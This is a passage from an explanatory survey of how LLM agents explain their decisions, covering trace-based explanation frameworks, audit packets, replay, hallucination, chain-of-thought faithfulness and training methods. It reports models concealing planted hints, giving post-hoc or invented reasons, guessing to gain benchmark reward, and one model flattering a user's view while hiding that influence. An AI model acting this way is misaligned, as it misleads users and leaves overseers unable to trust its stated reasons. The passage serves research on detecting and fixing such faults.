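A user can still find inconsistencies from answers alone, for example by asking a question both ways round, as in the earlier test with the two novels. But the user can't tell from the answers what caused an inconsistency.

A developer who runs an open-weight model herself can do almost everything in the last column, though she usually lacks the training data. The laboratory's view is also limited, because it doesn't see the software that a developer runs around its model. If the shop's code shortens the order history before sending it, the laboratory receives only the shortened version.

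Auditors have no column because their access depends on what the company hands over. Raza and colleagues say that auditors need reproducible records that link each outcome to the decisions behind it and let them check that nobody has altered the files. A user needs a plain-language summary and a way to appeal. The records and the summary can come from the same trace, but if the company supplies only the summary, the auditor can't work back from it to the evidence.

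### Explaining the system as well as the model

*From Models to Systems* (Roth, Edwards et al., 2026) argues that when a model works with tools, explanations should cover the whole system. An explanation of the model alone might identify the words in the prompt that most influenced the agent's decision to refuse a refund. A system-level explanation would also cover which tools the agent used, how it used them, and how the results affected its actions. In the shop, the explanation might be that the agent queried the order database, received a delivery date 41 days in the past, and refused because the limit was 30 days.

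The log records the query and the date. The word "because" is harder to justify, since the log shows that the date came before the refusal but not that the agent would have decided differently without it. Roth and colleagues require causal influence, which a list of tool calls doesn't establish.

System-level explanation also covers more than failure attribution. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) observes that failure attribution typically starts from an explicit sign of failure, such as a wrong answer or an error. The customer would want to know the reason for the refusal even if the shop intended it.

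### From an execution trace to an explanation

Vineis and colleagues built a framework that takes a user's goal and the trace of a finished run, and produces a structured report and a short explanation for non-specialists. It works in six stages:

1. Software converts the log into a standard sequence of steps, keeping what the agent wrote separate from what the tools returned.
2. A language model splits the goal into requirements that someone could check separately.
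3. At each step, a language model proposes whether the agent treats a requirement as settled, judging by its next action, and what evidence the trace contains. Every proposal must point to a specific entry.
4. Fixed rules discard proposals that point to a missing entry or to one of the wrong type.
5. Fixed rules compare the agent's behaviour with the evidence and assign a label.
6. A language model writes the explanation from the report alone.

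The labels cover every combination of behaviour and evidence:

| Agent acts as if the requirement is settled | Evidence in its own text | Evidence from a tool | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
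| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

The behaviour fits the evidence in the first four rows but not in the last four. Suppose someone asks an agent which of two film directors was born first. The agent looks up one director, finds that he was born in 1941, and names him without looking up the other. The other director's birth year is then "ungrounded", and the explanation should mention that the agent didn't look it up.

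If the agent had first written "the other was born in 1950, as I recall", the label could change to "self grounded", which counts as a match. The framework doesn't check whether the agent's information is correct. An invented date can therefore serve as internal evidence, so readers should treat "self grounded" as a warning.

### How the explanations compare with a plain prompt

The researchers tested the framework on 548 traces of agents answering questions from two benchmarks, GAIA and HotpotQA. They ran two of the agents themselves and took the traces of the third from an existing dataset, TRAIL. For 32 traces, human annotators built a reference report by hand. The score for a generated report is

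$$\text{NFI} = \frac{\sum_t \text{matched}(R_t^{\text{gen}}, R_t^{\text{GT}})}{\sum_t |R_t^{\text{GT}}|}$$

where R_t^GT holds the requirements in the human report at step t and R_t^gen those in the generated one. If the human report has 20 entries over all steps and the generated report gets 16 of them entirely right, the score is 0.8. One wrong label or piece of evidence makes an entry count as an error.

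The framework scored 0.816 on average. The same language model scored 0.061 when asked to fill in the whole report in one go. The framework did worst on the TRAIL traces, at 0.644. This may be because those traces contain mostly the agent's own reasoning and no explicit calls to outside tools, but there were only eight of them.

The gap between 0.816 and 0.061 exaggerates how bad the plain model's explanations are. Its task was to complete a complicated form without an error, and the human ratings of the finished explanations differ much less:

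| Explanations that people rated positively | Full framework (32) | Report by plain LLM, same final stage (31) | Plain LLM from the raw trace (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least partly faithful to the trace | 100% | 87% | 54% |
| Contains the essential information | 94% | 48% | 73% |
| Good overall | 97% | 55% | 31% |

The plain explanations show that an explanation can be plausible without being accurate. People judged nearly three quarters of them adequately complete but rejected almost half as unfaithful to the trace. The plain prompt also produced no explanation for 99 of the 548 traces, even with up to 20 attempts each.

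Vineis and colleagues had another language model rate the larger set, and it too preferred the framework. However, it was more lenient than the human raters, approving 83% of the 23 plain explanations that both rated for overall quality, compared with their 22%. It was stricter about faithfulness when it had the structured report to compare against. It then rejected 14 of the 16 explanations that people had found unfaithful to the trace, but also about 20 that people had accepted.

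The human study used 12 questions for the comparison, and all the tasks were question answering. The ratings also don't measure whether a user who sees the explanation would notice more errors or make better decisions.

### Accurate about the record, silent about the reason

The framework can explain only behaviour and evidence that the trace contains, as Vineis and colleagues stress. Suppose a hiring agent retrieves two CVs, checks every qualification, and picks one candidate because of the name on the CV. The report could list each qualification as externally grounded and show no mismatch. The explanation would describe the checks correctly but omit the name's effect on the decision.

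So an explanation can be faithful to the trace without being faithful to what caused the output. Inferring the agent's commitments from its actions doesn't solve this problem. An agent that stops searching because it has reached a limit on tool calls may look like one that treats the question as settled.

### The Minimal Explanation Packet

A framework of this kind can use only what the log contains. Chaduvula and colleagues propose that a system save a Minimal Explanation Packet with each decision. The packet contains the explanation, the evidence and context it rests on, and signals of how reliable it is. For an airline-booking agent, these might be the sequence of reasoning and actions, the tool results and changes to memory, and a set of checks on the agent's behaviour.

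Raza and colleagues, an overlapping team, specify a fuller packet. It contains a summary of the plan with the alternatives the agent rejected, the inputs, outputs and errors of every tool, identifiers for the retrieved documents, any safety rules the run triggered, and an estimate of the energy used. It also contains signatures, timestamps and hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file almost certainly changes the code. Auditors can therefore use hashes to detect later changes to a log, but not to tell whether it was incomplete or false from the start.

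The proposed gate releases a decision only if the signatures are valid, the hashes match, the executed steps match the plan closely enough, and the measured gap between demographic groups is small enough. Otherwise, the system alerts a person and reverses what it can. The algorithm checks for a group gap using the traces of a single decision, but detecting one requires comparing many decisions or rerunning a case with the personal details changed.

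One of the suggested measures shows how little a formal check may establish. It scores the faithfulness of an answer with citations as

$$A_f = \frac{|D_{\text{cite}} \cap D_{\text{ret}}|}{\max\{1, |D_{\text{cite}}|\}}$$

where D_cite is the set of documents the answer cites and D_ret the set that the system retrieved. An answer that cites four documents, three of them retrieved, scores 0.75. The measure would catch an invented reference. But the earlier answer that cited an article on Berlin's nightlife for the capital of Germany would score a perfect 1, because the system had retrieved the article. The score requires neither that the document supports the statement nor that the model used it.

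The evidence for the packet is thin. Raza and colleagues offer no deployed system, reference implementation or user study. Chaduvula and colleagues used the packet's parts to organise an analysis of two agent benchmarks. GPT-5, which was not shown the outcomes, checked each trace for violations of six behavioural rules. On 50 airline tasks, it flagged the agent for keeping an inconsistent record of the situation in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Runs with this flag succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it.

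They conclude in their abstract that inconsistency "reduces success probability by 49%", but the study shows only a correlation. Harder tasks might cause both the inconsistency and the failure. The percentages also imply 31 successes and 19 failures, while the paper's summary of the same benchmark lists 28 and 22. Incorrect tool use was flagged more often in successful runs than in failed ones, so a flag in a packet doesn't by itself explain what went wrong. The study did not compare auditors who had a packet with auditors who had an ordinary log.

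### Replaying a run

Both versions of the packet rely on replay, in which someone reruns an agent from its log under the original conditions. The rerun is deterministic, meaning that it repeats the same steps exactly, only if the log contains the model version, the prompts, the sampling settings and random seed, the contents of memory and every tool result. The software feeds the stored results to the agent instead of calling the tools again, so that the rerun doesn't, for example, pay a refund twice.

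An exact repeat confirms that the log is complete enough to reproduce the decision. To find out what caused the decision, the investigator has to change something. Raza and colleagues define the influence of a tool result *t* as

$$\Delta_t = d\big(O(T),\, O(T \setminus t)\big)$$

where O(T) is the outcome with all tool results, O(T∖t) is the outcome after someone removes or replaces *t*, and d measures the difference. In the shop, an investigator could replace the note "frequent returner" with a neutral one and see whether the agent still refuses. This would give her evidence for the "because" in a system-level explanation without access to the activations. As with deleted reasoning steps, an unchanged outcome wouldn't show that the agent had ignored the note.

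Replay becomes less exact once the investigator changes a step. The agent may then make a tool call that wasn't in the original run, so the log has no result for it. A live call may return something different from what it would have returned at the time. If the model is hosted, the provider may also retire the version, and small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers can change the text even with a fixed seed.

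Repeated runs can deal with some of this randomness. If the agent refuses the refund in 18 of 20 reruns with the original note and in 5 of 20 with the neutral one, the note very probably matters. But testing 30 tool results with 20 reruns each takes 600 runs. Chaduvula and colleagues spent $11.36 on running their agent on 50 airline tasks, or about 23 cents per task. At that rate, explaining one decision with 600 runs would cost up to $136, which is affordable for a disputed loan but far too expensive for a routine refund. They give no cost for producing the packet, and although they list consistency under replay among its checks, they report no replay results.

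## Why the same failures recur in all four strategies

Four conditions that the strategies largely share could account for failures as different as an unmentioned hint, a citation to an unused page, a certificate left out of a summary and an invented name in an activation reading. Language models write most of the explanations, and they fill gaps with likely text. Training rewards something other than faithfulness. A single sequential account has to represent computation that runs along several routes at once. People seldom have an independent record of the true reasons, so they can't correct a wrong explanation.

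### Filling gaps with likely text

*TRACE* (2026) points out that a model can write a plausible chain of thought whether or not the steps caused its answer, because such words and steps often occur together in training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why likely text is so often false in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

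Their argument starts with pre-training and compares writing with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as a judge if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible errors. If V is the set of valid statements, then

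$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of the test it gets wrong, and δ measures how badly calibrated it is. A question about one person's birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. If the model gets 10% of the test wrong and δ is 0.01, it must write errors at least 2 × 0.10 − 2/364 − 0.01, or about 18%, of the time.

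Models can accurately tell correct spellings from incorrect ones because spelling, unlike birthdays, follows patterns. In a simplified setting, the hallucination rate after pre-training is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, even if the data contain no errors.

Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is right with probability p earns p on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. If it loses L points for each error, guessing earns p − L(1 − p), which is better than abstaining only when p is above L/(1 + L). *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy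 than GPT-5-mini, but it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues also tested models with prompts that stated scoring rules equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points per error. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero under these rules, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

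The argument applies fully to ordinary facts inside an explanation, such as a novel's page count. Kalai and colleagues write that it also covers reasoning models and systems that search. But the bound doesn't apply to claims about the model's own process. The theorem classifies each text as either valid or an error, and the same explanation of why the answer is Austin would have to be both, because its faithfulness depends on whether the model computed Texas.

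The underlying idea still seems to apply to explanations. Training text describes how people add numbers, not how a particular model does, so asking a model how it added 36 and 59 is like asking it for a birthday that its training data never mentioned. The likely answer is the schoolbook method, which is what Claude 3.5 Haiku gave. The part about scoring applies less well, because a benchmark that grades only the answer neither rewards a model for inventing a reason nor penalizes it for saying "I can't tell how I got this". Pressure to invent reasons comes from raters who judge the explanation itself.

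Whether models must hallucinate depends partly on the definition. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can avoid hallucination on every input. Both can be true because Xu's team defines hallucination as any departure from a correct function, so "I don't know" would presumably count as a hallucination wherever an answer exists. A model could also decline to explain itself, which would reduce false claims about its reasoning but leave the user without an explanation.

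Gap-filling accounts for inventions but not for omissions, such as an unmentioned hint or a lost certificate.

### Rewarding something other than faithfulness

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the usual reward for reasoning tasks as

$$R_{\text{out}}(x, y) = \mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x, y) = \text{correct}\}$$

The reward is 1 if the verifier accepts answer y to question x, and 0 otherwise. The chain of thought z doesn't appear in it, so any two chains that end in the same answer earn the same reward. The average reward over many attempts is

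$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,R_{\text{out}}(x, y), \qquad \text{where } \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

and π is the probability that the model assigns. Training can raise this average only by making right answers more frequent. Suppose honest chains and rationalisations both lead to the right answer 90% of the time. The average reward is then 0.9 whether the model always writes honest chains or never does. If rationalisations were right slightly more often, training would favour them. On a problem too hard to solve without writing the steps down, it would favour chains that do some of the work. The formula therefore predicts that training is indifferent to faithfulness, not that it steadily destroys it.

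Rewarding the steps as well doesn't necessarily help. A process reward scores each step, but if it scores only correctness, a correct step earns the same reward whether the model used it or ignored it.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested how rewarding only the final answer affects chains of thought. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured the causal importance and sufficiency of its chains before and after training. To measure causal importance, they cut the chain after each token, made the model answer, and compared the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full chain. The score is zero if the chain never changes that probability. To measure sufficiency, they deleted the answer from the chain and checked whether GPT-4o-mini reached the same conclusion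 from the rest with and without seeing the question.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, and they tended to fall substantially where it improved by less. On the tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well or better, so the reasoning text was probably unnecessary. The mixture of rises and falls is roughly what we would expect if the reward didn't depend on either property. When Yu and colleagues added rewards for the two properties, both improved and accuracy stayed about the same. This is strong evidence for the reward explanation, because changing the reward changed the chains. But an invented argument can score well on causal importance, as it can in the editing tests. The models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

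Other comparisons disagree on whether reinforcement learning makes models' reasoning less faithful. Barez and colleagues, citing Chua and Evans, report that DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason largely from rewards for right answers, mentioned hints 59% of the time, against 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no such reasoning training. Answer-only rewards evidently don't have to make models less open, although *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) cautions that mentioning a hint is just one aspect of faithfulness. *RFEval* (2026) compared differently trained versions of the same models and concluded that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful. In one model family, though, the version trained only with reinforcement learning scored 58.7%, slightly below the 60.1% for the version trained only on examples.

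Rewarding convincing text is more clearly counterproductive. Human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and reward models trained on their ratings learn the same preference. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that these reward models score plausible but unfaithful explanations highly because they have no access to what caused the answer. Any judge that reads only the text must give both versions of the Austin explanation the same score.

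The same reasoning applies to citations and activation readings. Answer-only training did not detectably reduce post-rationalization in citations. An NLA's loss rewards only reconstruction, and in small models confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. The argument is weaker for multi-agent systems, because developers often build them from existing models without training them together. But developers may still choose between designs by how many tasks each one completes, which also does not measure whether reasons were lost.

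Adding faithfulness to the reward isn't straightforward. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models to decide whether to act or abstain, and rewarded them when their decisions depended on their written reasoning. Faithfulness did not measurably improve, probably because the models could earn the reward by depending on the presence of reasoning text, regardless of its content. Results also varied more between random seeds than between rewards, so a single successful run would be weak evidence that a reward had improved faithfulness.

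### One story for several routes

Barez and colleagues trace much unfaithfulness to the transformer architecture. They cite a 2024 study by Dutta and colleagues, which found that LLMs generate answers along several parallel pathways while reasoning step by step. Asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model might simultaneously recall the answer as a fact, recognise it from the multiplication table for 8 and compute the division. A chain of thought that describes long division covers at most one of these routes. Related work found that when researchers block one route through a model, another can take over, which they call the Hydra effect. This would explain why deleting a written step often leaves the answer unchanged.

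Some of this evidence came from small models such as Llama-2 7B. Later traces of Claude 3.5 Haiku showed parallel routes in a commercial model, both when it added 36 and 59 and when it named the capital of the state containing Dallas. Wang also cites findings that models can recall and use an intermediate fact before they write it down, and that adjusting a few internal features can improve reasoning without any written chain. Not all of these experiments held the amount of computation fixed, so extra computation may explain part of the effect. Wang accepts that text matters more when a system forces the answer to depend on it, for example by passing the written steps to a program that calculates the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* also reports evidence that written chains can affect the answer in sufficiently large models.

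How damaging parallel routes are depends on how strict the standard is. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which deals with models that control robots, requires a single path,

$$o \to z_1 \to z_2 \to \dots \to z_K \to a$$

from the observation o through the stated steps to the action a, with no way around any of them. The Austin explanation would fail, because the model also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. Barez and colleagues, whose standard is more lenient, cite Fleisher's argument that an idealised causal model can give real understanding even though it leaves things out.

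The lenient standard is more useful for explanations, and a short text can meet it even when the computation is parallel. For example, "I estimated that the total was near 92 and used a memorised result to fix the last digit at 5" describes both of Haiku's routes. Parallel computation makes omissions likely, but it does not force an explanation to include a carried 1 that the model never computed.

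Redundancy causes trouble in the other strategies too. When passages are duplicated, it can be hard to tell which one a model used. A team of agents may have several reasons for a recommendation and state only one. An activation reading covers one layer and position at a time, which may be why an oracle's success depended so heavily on the layer.

### No record to correct against

When a model gives a false reason for its answer, there is usually nothing to check it against, whereas a verifier can catch a wrong sum and training can correct it. The lack of a check also makes the reward problem hard to fix, since nobody can reward a model for stating its true reasons without knowing what they are.

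Checking a model's claims against even a small record helps. Five secret words with known answers were enough to tune an oracle's confidence, and models that could test their own links removed most of the dead ones. Because of opacity, people sometimes lack a record they could have had, as when a company shows only a summary of a model's chain of thought.

A record alone isn't enough to find errors. GPT-4o seldom found the decisive step in a failed multi-agent run, even when it had the log. The lack of a record explains why errors survive, but not how they arise.

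### How well the evidence covers each strategy

In the table, "direct" evidence comes from an experiment that isolated or changed the supposed cause within that strategy. "Indirect" evidence is consistent with that cause but also with others. "Missing" means that none of the studies described so far addresses the question, though other studies may exist.

| Candidate cause | Chain of thought | Retrieval with citations | Multi-agent exchange | Reading activations |
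|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps with likely text | Indirect: invented page counts | Indirect: invented web addresses | Indirect: agents add ungrounded details | Direct: a verbalizer reported made-up facts that only it had learned |
| Rewarding something else | Direct: new rewards changed the chains | Direct for correctness, indirect for faithfulness | Missing | Direct: Flow-NLA's reward reduced unsupported claims |
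| One story for several routes | Direct, in a few traced cases | Indirect: duplicate sources | Indirect: several errors behind one failure | Indirect: results differ by layer |
| No independent record | Indirect: planted hints expose omissions | Direct for dead links, missing for influence | Indirect: detailed records reveal lost corrections | Direct for an oracle's confidence, missing for most readings |

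Reward has the best support as a common cause, because researchers have changed the reward in three of the strategies and seen the explanations change. Gap-filling doesn't apply to linear probes, since they write no text. The multi-agent column contains no direct evidence, so the case for common causes is weakest there.

### Whether the faults share more than a name

A sceptic could say that "hallucination" and "unfaithfulness" merely group unrelated faults. A citation can be wrong because the search missed the article, a certificate can be lost because of a limit on message length, and a verbalizer can invent a name because the name hardly affects the reconstruction. The repairs would be a better search, longer messages and a different loss, and each would fix only one of these faults. Even hallucination alone has several proposed causes. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* lists statistical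 pressure, limits on what any model can compute, and training on human approval, and notes that repairs could achieve more for some of these than for others.

The reward explanation also risks explaining too much, because some difference between the reward and faithfulness can be found after almost any failure. Wang makes this objection to a different theory, that extra computation explains most gains in reasoning. A theory that can be made to fit any result afterwards predicts very little. The reward explanation avoids the objection only where it predicts which change to the reward will alter which fault. It has done this for chains of thought and activation readings, but not for lost messages, where a length limit alone explains the missing certificate.

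However, local and common causes can work together. The length limit removes the certificate, and the company doesn't notice because it checks only whether the system completed the task. Handover losses and invented citations would then have different causes but persist for the same reason. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence, but it is an inference, and nobody has measured it across all four strategies.

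Researchers could test whether the failures share a cause by repairing one strategy and measuring the others. They could use a single model to write chains of thought, cite passages and exchange messages, and start its verbalizer from a copy of that model. Suppose they train the model to admit when it doesn't know a fact. If gap-filling is a common cause, the model should also invent fewer web addresses, and the verbalizer fewer names, while unmentioned hints and lost messages should stay about as frequent as before. If nothing changes outside the repaired strategy, that would support the sceptic's view.

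If the reward explanation is right, however, training a model to rely on its chain of thought needn't improve its citations, because the reward for citations hasn't changed. Adding a reward for real influence should still help when applied to each strategy separately. Either experiment needs a comparison model with the same amount of extra training but without the repair, because extra training alone might make a model more cautious and so improve its results in all four strategies.

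A cheaper study could run the planted-words test for citations on the 12 models from Young's hint tests. If the models that conceal hints are no more likely than the others to move their citations, it becomes harder to argue that both failures have a common cause within the model. A strong correlation would be less decisive, since more capable models might do better on both tests for unrelated reasons.

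## Checks, constraints and training meant to fix explanations

Developers can check an explanation after the model writes it, restrict how the system computes its answer, or train the model to explain itself differently. A single method rarely fixes all three problems: false claims, stated reasons that did not produce the answer, and hidden steps. Removing only the false claims also makes an explanation more convincing, which can make it harder to notice that the model did not use the reasons it gave.

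### Checking an explanation claim by claim

Suppose the purchasing system from the earlier example writes, "We chose supplier A because B's fire-safety certificate expired in March and A's is valid until next year." A claim-level checker splits the text into separate claims, looks each one up in a source, and labels it supported, contradicted or not covered. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) does this for biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. The score is the share of claims that the source supports, and ChatGPT scored 58%.

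The certificates can confirm both dates, but not that the dates were the reason for the system's choice. If the system preferred A only because A came first in the prompt, the dates would still be correct and the checker would find no error. The suppliers' documents don't describe how the system made its choice, so testing that requires an intervention, such as removing a passage to test a citation.

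The score also depends on how much the model writes. An explanation with three supported claims out of four scores 75%. Adding six trivial true statements raises the score to 90%, although the false claim is still there.

Splitting a text into claims can introduce errors. "The drug reduced deaths among older patients" becomes a different claim if the splitter drops "among older patients". In 2025 Metropolitansky and Larson of Microsoft Research published Claimify, which uses the surrounding text to work out what an ambiguous sentence means and leaves the sentence out if its meaning is still unclear. They reported that 99% of the claims it extracted followed from the original sentence. The checker then tests what the model wrote, but the sentences Claimify leaves out go unchecked.

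### Letting the model question its own draft

Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala and colleagues at Meta proposed in 2023, does without an outside source:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers these questions, in the better versions without seeing the draft, so that it can't simply repeat its mistakes.
4. It rewrites the draft to fit the new answers.

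One method has a model draft an answer and then check the facts in it with separate questions. A model asked to list politicians born in New York City may include Hillary Clinton. When it is then asked where Clinton was born, it answers Chicago and removes her from the list. The method relies on models being better at narrow questions than at broad ones. On one set of list questions, only about 17% of the entries from Llama 65B were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. For biographies, the method raised the FActScore from 55.9 to 71.4, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. The method doesn't correct an error if the model repeats it in the check.

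The last step is risky when the text explains a decision the model has already made. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, answered that *The Great Hunt* is longer than *House of Leaves* and justified this with a figure of more than 800 pages for *The Great Hunt*. If a check lowered that figure to 600, the reason would no longer support the answer. The model might then change its answer, which would be an improvement. Or it might keep the answer and give a true but irrelevant reason, which would hide its bias towards "yes" better than before.

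Checking earlier reduces this risk. In *Layered Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Sanwal, 2025), the model works through a question in layers and has to check each partial conclusion against a database or with a person before it goes on, so a correction can still affect the answer.

### A second model as judge

Many systems use another language model as the checker. These judges can disagree even about simple properties of a text. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) studied search agents that alternate between thinking, searching and reading results, and examined whether each final answer followed from the thinking just before it. One check looked for the answer's key words in that thinking. Another used a model trained to recognise when one text implies another.

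For an agent called DeSA-3B, 45% of answers passed the word check and 73% passed the implication check. The two checks gave the same result in only 46% of cases, no better than chance. Search-R1, one of the agents from the planted-words experiment, scored 81% on the word check and 58% on the implication check, so the two checks also ranked the agents differently.

Adding a second judge doesn't help much if both have the blind spots of the same model family.

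A judge that correctly rejects an explanation may still be unable to locate the fault. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the chain of thought reports no obstacles ahead. A judge with the camera image could tell that the report is false, but not that the car had detected the cyclist and misclassified it, so engineers might well repair the wrong component.

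### Making the written steps produce the answer

A developer can build a system so that the stated steps must produce the answer, instead of checking whether they did. In 2023 Lyu and colleagues proposed Faithful Chain-of-Thought, in which a language model translates the question into a program with comments, and a solver, such as a Python interpreter, runs the program to produce the answer. The method was more accurate than an ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten benchmarks.

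Take the question "A coat costs £80. There is a 25% sale, and members get £10 off. What does a member pay?" The model might write:

```python
price = 80
sale_price = price * 0.75       # 60
member_pays = sale_price - 10   # 50
```

The solver returns £50. The model could not have written one calculation and used another to get this answer. Anyone can read the steps and predict how changing one of them would affect the answer.

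But the question leaves the order of the discounts open. The model could also have written `(price - 10) * 0.75`, which gives £52.50. Suppose the user had added "I think it's £52.50", and the model chose that order because of the remark. The answer would still come from the program, but the program would contain no trace of the remark. In the terms of Zaman and Srivastava's experiment, the solver reduces the hint's direct effect on the answer to zero, so the hint affects the answer only through the program. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers the solving but not the translation.

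The comments aren't covered either. The interpreter ignores them, so a comment can give a false reason for a line without changing the result. The method also works only for questions that a program can express. Much of the difficulty in a medical or legal case is deciding what the facts are, and that decision is part of the translation.

### Models with most of their connections removed

Each component of an ordinary transformer is connected to many others, which makes any one computation hard to follow. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2026), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI constrained the model itself, training small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

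For each of several simple tasks, researchers removed as much of the model as they could without harming its performance on that task. The remaining part is called a circuit. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance, and people could read some of them in full.

One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit first detects that a quotation mark is present and whether it is single or double. At the end of the string, an attention step then finds the opening mark and copies its type, and the model outputs the matching mark. The researchers confirmed this account with deletion tests. The circuit still did the task after they removed the rest of the model, and removing the circuit made the model fail at it.

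This approach deals with hidden steps more directly than any check on text, but Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal capability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, removing more weights also lowers its capability. Nobody has a readable circuit for a diagnosis or a loan decision. Sparsity also does not change what a model writes about itself, so a sparse model that could chat might still falsely claim to carry the 1 when adding.

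### First attempts to train for faithfulness

In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) tried three ways of making chains of thought more faithful. They measured faithfulness by revealing a chain to the model one step at a time and recording how probable its final answer was after each step. For example, a chain that calculates 5! gets a high score if the model is unsure of the answer until it reads the line that multiplies the numbers, and a low score if the model is sure from the beginning.

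The researchers put chains with high faithfulness scores into the prompt as examples, and they also fine-tuned models on such chains. In a third method, they trained probes on each attention head to predict the faithfulness score, chose the heads where the probes did best, and shifted those heads' activations in the direction the probes associated with high scores. The examples and the fine-tuning brought slight gains that did not carry over to other datasets, and editing activations achieved even less.

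The measure may be part of the reason, because it gives a low score to a model that has memorised the answer, as do other tests that edit the chain of thought. The experiments therefore show that this score was hard to change, but they don't show that faithfulness can't be trained.

### Rewarding explanations that predict the model

More recent work judges a chain by what it lets a reader predict. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, start from a question with a planted cue, such as a user's opinion, and the same question without it. Their training then goes through these steps:

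1. The model answers both versions.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, the chain of thought and the answer. It predicts what the first model answered without the cue.
3. If the prediction is right, the chain counts as faithful.
4. If it is wrong, the first model rewrites its own chain to say that the cue influenced it. It gets up to ten attempts, and the researchers keep a rewrite only if the simulator now predicts correctly.
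5. Training makes the faithful chains more probable and the unfaithful ones less probable, and the cycle starts again.

In a typical first round, 80% of the chains are already faithful and rewriting repairs 90% of the rest, so 98% of the questions have a faithful chain to learn from. The loss for one question x is

$$L = -R\,\log p(r^+, y^+ \mid x) \;-\; \lambda R\,\log\big(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x) + \epsilon\big)$$

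where r⁺ and y⁺ are a faithful chain and its answer, r⁻ and y⁻ an unfaithful chain and its answer, λ is 0.4, and ε is a tiny number that keeps the logarithm finite. R weights the example by whether the chain helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone.

A chain that blames a cue which had no effect also leads the simulator astray, so the model can't earn the reward by confessing every time. The evaluation reflects this. It combines the recall, which is the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects, with the false positive rate (FPR), the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly flags:

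$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{FPR})}$$

On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, training raised the recall for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 12% to 87%, with a false positive rate below 3%. If that rate were exactly 3% before and after training, the G-mean would have risen from about 34% to 92%. Across four datasets, the gain was between 31 and 48 points. Predictions made from the answer alone were about as good as before, so the improvement came from the chains.

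Asking for honest chains of thought worked less well. With the best of several prompts, which described the test to the model, Qwen3-235B scored 25 points lower than the trained version. Earlier researchers had trained models on chains of thought rewritten to mention the cue, a method called verbalization fine-tuning. In a direct comparison, verbalization fine-tuning gained 5 points and counterfactual simulation training gained 27.

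In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut, which her husband had been saving, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. After training, gpt-oss-120b first argues that eating it was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes. It then writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answers no. The printed chain of thought from before training also mentions the user's opinion, though Hase and Potts write that it doesn't. But it goes on to argue that eating the doughnut was a minor matter, as if the opinion had played no part.

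All the questions had two possible answers, so the simulator only had to work out whether removing the cue would change the answer. A model could earn the full reward by admitting that it followed the user and inventing the rest of its chain of thought. The method therefore reveals one hidden cause but gives the model little incentive to make the rest of the explanation true.

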